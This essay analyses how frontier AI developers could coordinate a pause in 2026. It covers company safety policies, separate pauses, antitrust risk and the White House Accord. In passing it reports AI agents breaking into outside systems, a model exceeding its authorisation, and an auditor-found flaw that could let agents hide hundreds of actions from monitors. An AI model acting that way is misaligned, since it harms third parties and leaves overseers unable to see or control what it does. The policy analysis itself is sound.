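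They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed new reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally.

Anthropic reportedly justified the rewrite partly by arguing that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had passed a danger threshold, since passing one could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Any scheme in which developers judge their own models has this weakness, and a joint pause would make it worse, because the declaration would stop the whole industry.

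Deciding whether a model has passed a threshold is difficult even for a company that wants to be accurate. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, an ability that was one of its thresholds. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

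Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July, when it decided that AI tools that merely kept progress from slowing down would not meet the threshold. Anthropic had then changed its trigger three times in less than five months. If five companies shared a trigger, they would have to agree on each such change, or they could disagree about whether the pause had begun.

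In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations that the appendix does not cover. Rivals cannot predict from this statement when Anthropic would pause.

### What OpenAI and Google have written

OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

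Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's adoption of the framework's safeguards may also depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The framework describes these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

The OpenAI clause allows the company to do less if a single rival is careless. If each of four rivals independently had a 10 per cent chance of releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 34 per cent. The clause would then permit, but not require, a change, and the four conditions limit how much OpenAI could change. The second promise in Anthropic's appendix takes effect only when all relevant competitors are careful. These companies can therefore find a reason to relax more easily than they can meet the conditions for doing more.

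In September 2026, OpenAI promised that if it found that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it would respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. The promise did not mention rivals. OpenAI would decide for itself what was unacceptable, so other companies could not use the promise to predict a pause either.

### Anthropic's support for a joint pause

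On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on the possibility that AI systems could soon design and train their successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for a joint slowdown or pause with strict conditions. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. In practice, both American and Chinese developers would have to take part. Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

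The analysis casts doubt on Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially for a share offering three days before the report appeared, and it released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Critics suggested a pause would protect Anthropic's market position by keeping out new competitors. The AI scientists Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun thought the company had exaggerated how close AI was to improving itself.

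The releases do not show that Anthropic was insincere. It had supported a joint pause under conditions that nobody had met, so it had not promised to stop anything in the meantime. But a company that wanted only the publicity could have taken the same position without giving anything up. A better test would be whether Anthropic committed to stop if named rivals did. According to Fudan University, it expressed only a vague willingness to take part.

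Two days earlier, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, had argued in a policy paper that democratically elected governments should determine the pace of AI development, rather than any one company. The White House issued an executive order the same day that favored voluntary partnerships over compulsory approval of new models. Anthropic was waiting for its rivals and a means of verification, and the American government was not planning to impose a slowdown.

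### How everyone can end up waiting

Suppose developer A promises to stop training once developer B has stopped, and B promises to stop once A has. Both keep their promises if they both stop, but also if neither does, so the promises allow a joint pause but do nothing to start one.

A small change in the wording solves this. A could promise to stop on 1 March if B signs the same promise by 15 February, and B could promise the same about A. Both conditions are met once both companies have signed, which each can do safely before the pause begins.

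The published clauses from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closer to the first kind. They refer to what rivals have built or which safeguards those rivals have adopted, and they give no date. The word "stop" also oversimplifies Anthropic's second promise, which takes effect when rivals show that their models are safe. If a rival paused because it could not show this, the condition would not be met, and Anthropic would not have to join the pause.

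The level of safeguards that companies start with also matters. If two companies each copy the other's safeguards, neither has a reason to move from the level they both started at, whether it is strong or weak. This is why the reversal that Williams and Freund describe could have a large effect even if Anthropic's attitude to its rivals has barely changed. However, a strong starting level is fragile when there are many companies, because if one cuts its safeguards, or the others wrongly believe it has, they all have a reason to follow.

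Slow reporting can prolong the wait. Anthropic plans to publish its risk reports every three to six months. If companies A and B both followed that schedule and responded only in their next reports, B could take six months to respond to an improvement by A, and A could take another six months to respond to B. In early 2026, according to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer was publishing comparable explanations of its decisions to proceed, so Anthropic would have had little evidence to respond to.

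### What the two companies stopped

The table shows the separate pauses from July to September 2026 and one earlier pause that OpenAI disclosed in July. RL stands for reinforcement learning. The lag is the time from the start of a pause to its public disclosure.

| Activity stopped | Start | Made public | Lag | End | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of one model | before July | July | several weeks or more | limited use resumed several weeks before disclosure | the model had taken actions its users did not want |
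| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | about 20 July | described on 18 August | up to about 4 weeks | in stages | its agents had broken into another company's systems |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | 23 July | 31 August | 39 days | not known | its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | by 4 August | 18 August | at least 14 days | after two weeks | to strengthen security and monitoring |
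| Anthropic: higher-risk RL training environments | not known | 31 August | not known | after several weeks | to improve alignment and security |
| OpenAI: internal work on the model Astra that did not meet new controls | by 7 August | 7 August | not known | in stages | Astra might be capable of critical cyberattacks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | by 18 August | 18 August | not known | 28 August | to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards first |
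| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September | by 25 September | at most 5 days | 1 October | a research model had gained limited internet access |

The timing of the first entry comes from IT Brief New Zealand. Most of the details for July and August come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI described the two-week pause there in the past tense, which suggests that it had ended by 18 August and so had begun by 4 August. A later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (2026), reports the restart of the largest run. The Anthropic entries come from Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported the 7 August announcement in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

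The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems and fixing the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the pause began 11 days earlier, which gives a start date of 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which does not fit the 11 days and may be a misprint for the 20th.

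News agencies also disagreed about why OpenAI paused. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's later account supports the Press Trust of India's explanation.

OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, Reuters reported at the end of September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This decision concerned only the release, so it is best treated separately from the 11-day pause, although the two overlapped.

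### How late rivals heard

None of these stops lasted very long, so delays in announcing them mattered. Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations had lasted 39 days before the company announced it, although it had disclosed the break-ins themselves on 30 July. That delay is more than twice the 17 days beyond which secret training became profitable in the earlier example of a six-week pause. The two delays differ, because the example concerned hidden cheating and Anthropic was late in revealing its own restraint, but a rival willing to match a pause still cannot do so until it knows about it.

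OpenAI's two-week RL pause was apparently over by the time the company revealed it, so a rival that wanted to join would have started just as OpenAI finished. Similarly, OpenAI took an internal model out of use earlier in the year and had partly returned it to use several weeks before the public learned of the withdrawal.

Late news of a restart can do more harm. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. A competitor that had paused in September to match OpenAI could have been pausing alone for three weeks without knowing it. Under the monthly payoffs of the pause game, that competitor would have lost about 1.5 units compared with racing. OpenAI had not promised to announce a restart, whereas Eisenhower promised in December 1959 to give notice before resuming nuclear tests.

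OpenAI's internal alarms are much faster than its public announcements. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI could therefore tell other developers about a pause on the day it started, though it might want time to confirm the facts and fix security holes before publishing details.

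Outsiders could confirm little of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, other developers would need such confirmation before agreeing that the conditions for restarting had been met.

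The descriptions also did not specify exactly what had stopped. In September, OpenAI announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Tribune's quotes about the restart cover RL training and internal inference (running the models inside the company). A rival could not tell from those quotes whether pretraining had been affected or had restarted.

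### Whether one pause led to another

Alaga and Schuett's scheme came closest to a trial on 7 August. OpenAI had evidence that Astra might pass the company's highest danger threshold for cyberattacks, so it paused some work on the model and announced the pause the same day. This covered the first two steps of the scheme and, because all of OpenAI's rivals could read the announcement, part of the third. No rival is known to have paused in response, and none had agreed to.

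Neither company cited the other's pause as a reason for its own. OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the July break-in and the evidence about Astra, both of which concerned its own models. Its September pause followed another incident in its own research systems.

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, before OpenAI had announced either its RL pause or its restrictions on Astra. OpenAI's RL pause was apparently over, and its largest run had restarted, before Anthropic revealed its own pauses on 31 August. Neither company could therefore have been reacting to those public announcements by the other.

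Anthropic may instead have been reacting to OpenAI's accident. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the break-in, and Anthropic stopped its evaluations three days later. The short interval does not prove that news of the break-in led Anthropic to check its own tests. If the news did prompt that check, Anthropic was responding to a warning about a shared danger, not matching OpenAI's restraint.

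One of Anthropic's pauses is harder to date relative to OpenAI's announcements. Its halt to higher-risk RL environments lasted several weeks and became public on 31 August. The halt could have begun after OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, 24 days earlier, and so might have been a response to it. If the halt had ended by the time Anthropic described it, it is unlikely to have begun after OpenAI's longer statement of 18 August, because several weeks would probably not fit into the 13 days between them.

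These pauses do not fit the pause game well, because OpenAI stopped training without any promise from its rivals and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It most likely stopped because continuing had become risky for OpenAI itself, since another break-in by its agents could have brought lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, whatever other developers did. A company can have good reason to stop alone for a week or two to repair its own systems and still refuse to stop alone for six months in response to a danger that all developers create together.

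The public evidence is not enough to determine whether the companies influenced each other privately. Executives and safety staff at rival developers know each other, and some work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They may have exchanged warnings in July that neither company has mentioned. Such warnings would have spread faster than any public announcement that summer, but companies outside those conversations would have learned nothing from them.

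## The joint call to slow down of September 2026 and the antitrust suit

While OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing work separately, people at the leading companies were asking for a way to slow down together. In July 2026, employees of AI companies and others signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the signatories called for the ability to slow AI development later, rather than for a pause. They warned that AI's capabilities might grow faster than people could understand or control.

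The signatories did not all have the same speed in mind. Dean Ball, a policy writer, wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than that of summer 2026. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent and wanted time for work such as independent audits of AI companies. A company could therefore support "pacing" without seeing any reason to slow down yet.

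### Amodei's three steps

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

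He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
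2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he also said that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones. If that lead were eight months, American companies could take at most eight extra months, not the year or two he hoped for, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

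### Agreement within nine hours

The heads of three rival developers replied the same day. Berkowitz gives the times, which are Eastern Time.

| Person | Time | What he endorsed | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 a.m. | slower progress, through the three steps | to admit embedded evaluators, whatever others did |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | about 11 a.m. | the essay, in the words "Dario is right" | nothing |
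| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 12:30 p.m. | pacing, embedded evaluators and federal safety rules | to admit embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 7 p.m. | the essay's direction, with details still to settle | nothing |

Two of the four had promised to give evaluators access, but none had promised a date, a rate of progress or a limit on training. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

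The posts made it common knowledge that all four publicly favoured a slower pace. They also made it easier to propose an actual pause, because a company that wanted one had less reason to fear that the others would refuse.

Endorsing a slowdown falls well short of convincing rivals that anyone will stop. Suppose that, because of the posts, each company thought a given rival was 80 per cent likely to join a pause, up from 60 per cent. If its three rivals decided independently, the chance that all three would join would rise from 22 to 51 per cent, still below the two thirds that the pause game requires. To reach two thirds, each rival would have to be about 87 per cent likely to join.

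The posts may not justify that increase, because they took no effort to write and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down. Musk's post was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But he later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of the models. If SpaceXAI held back only its releases while Anthropic slowed its training, SpaceXAI could privately overtake Anthropic while both companies said they were pacing development.

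Altman also announced a more costly decision that day, telling Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This eased one of the pressures to race, though it did not commit OpenAI to slower training.

The companies showed little sign of a joint slowdown over the following weeks. OpenAI's September training pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra both followed problems with its own models. In mid-November, the Tom's Guide article *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* noted that Anthropic was still developing more advanced systems. None of this broke a promise, because no leader had made a commitment that would have prevented their company from starting its largest training run or releasing a new model on 13 September.

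The promise about evaluators was more specific, and Anthropic has begun to keep it. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was working with embedded evaluators. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they could shorten the detection lag in a later pause. Somebody inside each company would see whether training had stopped, though rivals would benefit only if the evaluators could tell them.

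### Agreeing to pause and happening to pause

American antitrust law makes the second of Amodei's steps risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge agreements in two ways. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But some agreements are illegal per se, regardless of their effect. These include price fixing and "naked" agreements between competitors to restrict output, whose only purpose is to reduce competition.

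A court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. The law firm thinks a safety justification probably wouldn't save the agreement if the court classed it as a naked restraint. Wording and structure therefore matter a great deal. Developers that fund safety research together but set their own timetables are in a much better legal position than developers that agree to slow down collectively.

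Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. If Anthropic stops pretraining on 1 March because it considers its next model dangerous, and OpenAI reads about this and stops a week later for its own reasons, they have acted alike without agreeing to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour is not enough even to bring a case to trial. Plaintiffs must also allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement.

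Such facts need not include a signed contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices and other restrictions. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew the others had received it. Each also risked losing business if it complied alone. Most of the restrictions went into force, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other.

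This is a serious problem for a joint pause. The Court inferred an agreement partly because every distributor knew what the others had been asked to do, and partly because complying made little business sense unless the others complied too. A pause in a coordination game has both features. The better the companies make their plans common knowledge, the stronger the evidence that they have agreed. A notice that names five companies, sets a common date and publishes their written confirmations would leave almost no doubt that they had agreed.

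A conditional commitment, or public offer to act if a rival does, can also bring legal trouble by itself. In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting its main competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. U-Haul settled. An offer to stop training if named rivals stop has the same form, though with a much better motive.

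The table gives a rough ranking of the options, based on these cases and on Holland & Knight's analysis.

| What happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| one developer pauses for its own reasons and announces it | low, since nobody has agreed to anything |
| each developer decides for itself to admit evaluators | low, for the same reason |
| developers share safety tests or warnings about threats | fairly low if they leave out prices and product plans |
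| developers agree on tests a model must pass before training continues | uncertain, and higher if the tests delay new models |
| developers agree to stop training on a common date | high, and possibly illegal whatever the reason |

The risk also makes a joint pause harder to achieve in the pause game. Suppose that lawsuits would reduce each developer's payoff by L units, but only if all the developers paused by agreement. The joint pause is then worth 4 − L, and the required belief rises from two thirds to 2/(3 − L). At L = 0.5 it is 80 per cent. From L = 1 upwards, a developer would race even if it were certain that all its rivals would pause. A legal waiver that reduced L to zero would only bring the required belief back down to two thirds.

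### The class action

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money.

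Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' posts as acceptance, according to Legal 500's Spanish-language column *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says the danger is leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies.

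The posts were too vague to be a good basis for a pause, but that vagueness should help the companies in court. Saying that the industry ought to slow down is different from agreeing to do so, and the posts named no specific rate or date. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult if the only known slowdowns have other explanations. But the replies came within hours of a proposal addressed to the whole industry, which resembles the letter to the film distributors. The companies had also been talking in private. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down.

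The case was still at an early stage in late autumn. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part of the dispute to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that by 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. By early December, there was no known ruling on whether the posts amounted to an illegal agreement.

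Even a weak case can affect what companies say. A plaintiff who wins under the Sherman Act can recover three times the loss, so if 20 million subscribers each lost $5 of value, the companies would owe $300 million. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an executive not to answer the next such essay in public. Such silence would leave developers less sure of each other's intentions.

In November, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit with the opposite aim, asking a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. The non-profits say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including their computers. A court order would impose the same obligation on all five companies without any agreement between them, and so avoid the antitrust problem. It would also be far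 more drastic than anything the companies' leaders had endorsed.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei foresaw the legal problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated between the companies or at least enabled their talks. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to start building public confidence in its safety.

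Several current and former officials have sided with Altman. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Companies can also use the department's business review procedure to ask whether it would object to a planned collaboration.

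Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different activities. Kanter and Altman were talking about safety work, which does not require anyone to slow down, while Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of progress. The authorities' best-known reassurance, a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, covers sharing technical information about threats. Mondaq cautions that the statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Vinson & Elkins, a law firm cited in the Legal 500 column, considers joint safety tests lawful but thinks the rule of reason would be a weak defence for an agreement to slow innovation.

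There is also little official guidance. In July, the newsletter aicentral explained in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the government had withdrawn its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and not yet replaced them. The old guidelines described some kinds of collaboration that the authorities would normally leave alone.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies to share information about loss of control over their systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. By mid-September, the bill had reportedly become part of the annual defense bill. As described, the exemption would not permit a joint pause, but a developer whose model failed a dangerous-capability test could warn its rivals the same day, and each could then decide for itself whether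 to pause.

Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have resisted a broader waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were asking for protection from new competitors. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the combination, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion, but his agency would help decide whether to act against a joint pause.

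### The White House Accord

President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the Accord's commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei wrote in November that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

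Meta and Nvidia, which had taken no part in the exchange of 12 September, joined the Accord, and Google and SpaceXAI accepted outside checks that they had not promised then. But the Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could have good internal controls, an auditor and an attentive board and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed.

All four defendants in the class action signed the Accord, but the Legal 500 column argues that the president's support does not protect them, because the government brought the companies together to regulate themselves without giving them any guarantee or immunity. *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) supports this view. In that case, the Supreme Court held that immunity had to come from a law, so oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

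The Accord may still give companies some protection in practice, since a Justice Department under the same president is unlikely to sue them for keeping promises they made at the White House. Private plaintiffs can still sue. The companies also need little protection for the Accord's known commitments, because each can adopt controls and hire an auditor without agreeing with its competitors on how fast to develop AI.

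Before the essay appeared, Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher whom thezvi quotes, had proposed a stronger arrangement, an industry consortium modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Under that section, the government can approve agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The consortium would share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays, which both the Accord and the posts of 12 September lacked.

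### A safety agreement or a cartel

Companies in a cartel agree to produce less so that all of them earn more. In the pause game, too, every developer does better if they all pause. The payoffs would be the same whether the gain came from avoiding a disaster or from spending less on training and facing weaker competition, so a company's support for a joint pause is poor evidence of its motives.

Anthropic's commercial position makes critics more suspicious of the call to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Anthropic would keep its lead if all the leading companies slowed by the same proportion.

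The rules could also keep new companies out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford requirements that would ruin a newcomer. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year but 40 per cent for one that takes in $500 million. A smaller company might need far less evaluation, but much of the work of examining a training process is the same whatever the company's revenue.

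A company that helps set a shared safety threshold for a type of model also influences when a competitor's model can pass it, as aicentral points out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own interest, but it is also the kind of company the rules could harm.

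Amodei had answered part of this criticism in August. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed the frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the regulations Anthropic had supported exempted companies below a certain size. The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws work similarly.

Exempting small developers is a good answer to the charge that safety rules will crush newcomers, but it does not help subscribers, who would still get slower improvements from the leading companies. It also weakens a pause, because any exempt developer that nears the frontier gives the leaders a reason to resume. Covering small developers would make the pause more secure but would also stop them from catching up, which is what the critics fear. An exemption that ended once a model reached a certain capability would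 reduce this conflict, since the limit would apply only to developers that had already caught up.

On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to prove their sincerity by slowing down without waiting for the government. He said that a refusal would expose their appeal as an attempt to gain control over regulation or influence the election. This test is unfair to a company in a coordination game, because it would lose by slowing down alone. If the companies slowed down together, they would risk an antitrust suit like the one filed six days later. The test works better for embedded evaluators, because each company can admit them on its own without falling far behind its competitors.

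## Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's proposed common limits, November 2026

Two months after David Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model. It also adopted a fixed waiting period during which its staff may not use a newly trained model to build more capable ones. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a limit on development that all frontier developers would promise not to cross.

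| | Training delay | Waiting period | Common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | pretraining of Anthropic's next model | use of a new model in research on more capable ones | development beyond an agreed score |
| When it starts | November 2026, the planned start of the run | whenever a new model finishes training | whenever a developer reaches the score |
| When it ends | January 2027 or later | after 14 days at Anthropic, or 60 to 90 days under the law it wants | when researchers can monitor models well enough |
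| Who has adopted it | Anthropic | Anthropic, as an experiment | nobody |

### What Anthropic postponed

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about the delay. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

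Much of Anthropic's work continued during the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller research runs continued and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic released the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse.

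Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following, including senior team leaders. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Many of those who had already switched came from the pretraining and reinforcement learning teams, so the transfers may slow Anthropic's progress beyond the six-week delay.

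Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. Because Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied, a rival that wanted to stop for the same period could not tell whether to plan for six weeks or six months.

### A start date that nobody outside had seen

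Anthropic had never published the original November date. Tech Trenches points out that the company's own documents are the only evidence for both the plan and the delay. Outsiders cannot distinguish a real delay from an ordinary gap between two training runs. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement.

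The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, filed on 26 October, which critics cite to show that the delay was old news. In the passage that Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to postpone pretraining its next base model by "more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. The length and the security reason both match Amodei's account, so this is very probably the same delay. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has a stronger reason to be truthful there than in an essay.

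The critics are therefore right that Amodei's announcement contained little news about the delay. But the early disclosure in the prospectus would have been useful to a rival. In the summer, developers had revealed several of their pauses only weeks after starting them. The prospectus appeared before the postponed run was due to begin, so a rival that read it could have postponed its own run at about the same time. The rival would not have learned the planned start or the likely end. The disclosure was also listed among the risks to investors, where nobody would look for an invitation to join the delay. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes another line from the prospectus, which states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

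The evaluators working inside Anthropic could settle the question by checking internal schedules and publicly confirming when the run starts. As of early December, none appears to have done so.

Despite the delay, the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press. Tech Trenches cautions that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay before trading began on 19 November, so the price may already have reflected it.

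### A clock for each model

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's waiting period applies to every new model that "advances the frontier". For 14 days after training ends, staff may not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer and to let an expert agency extend it substantially.

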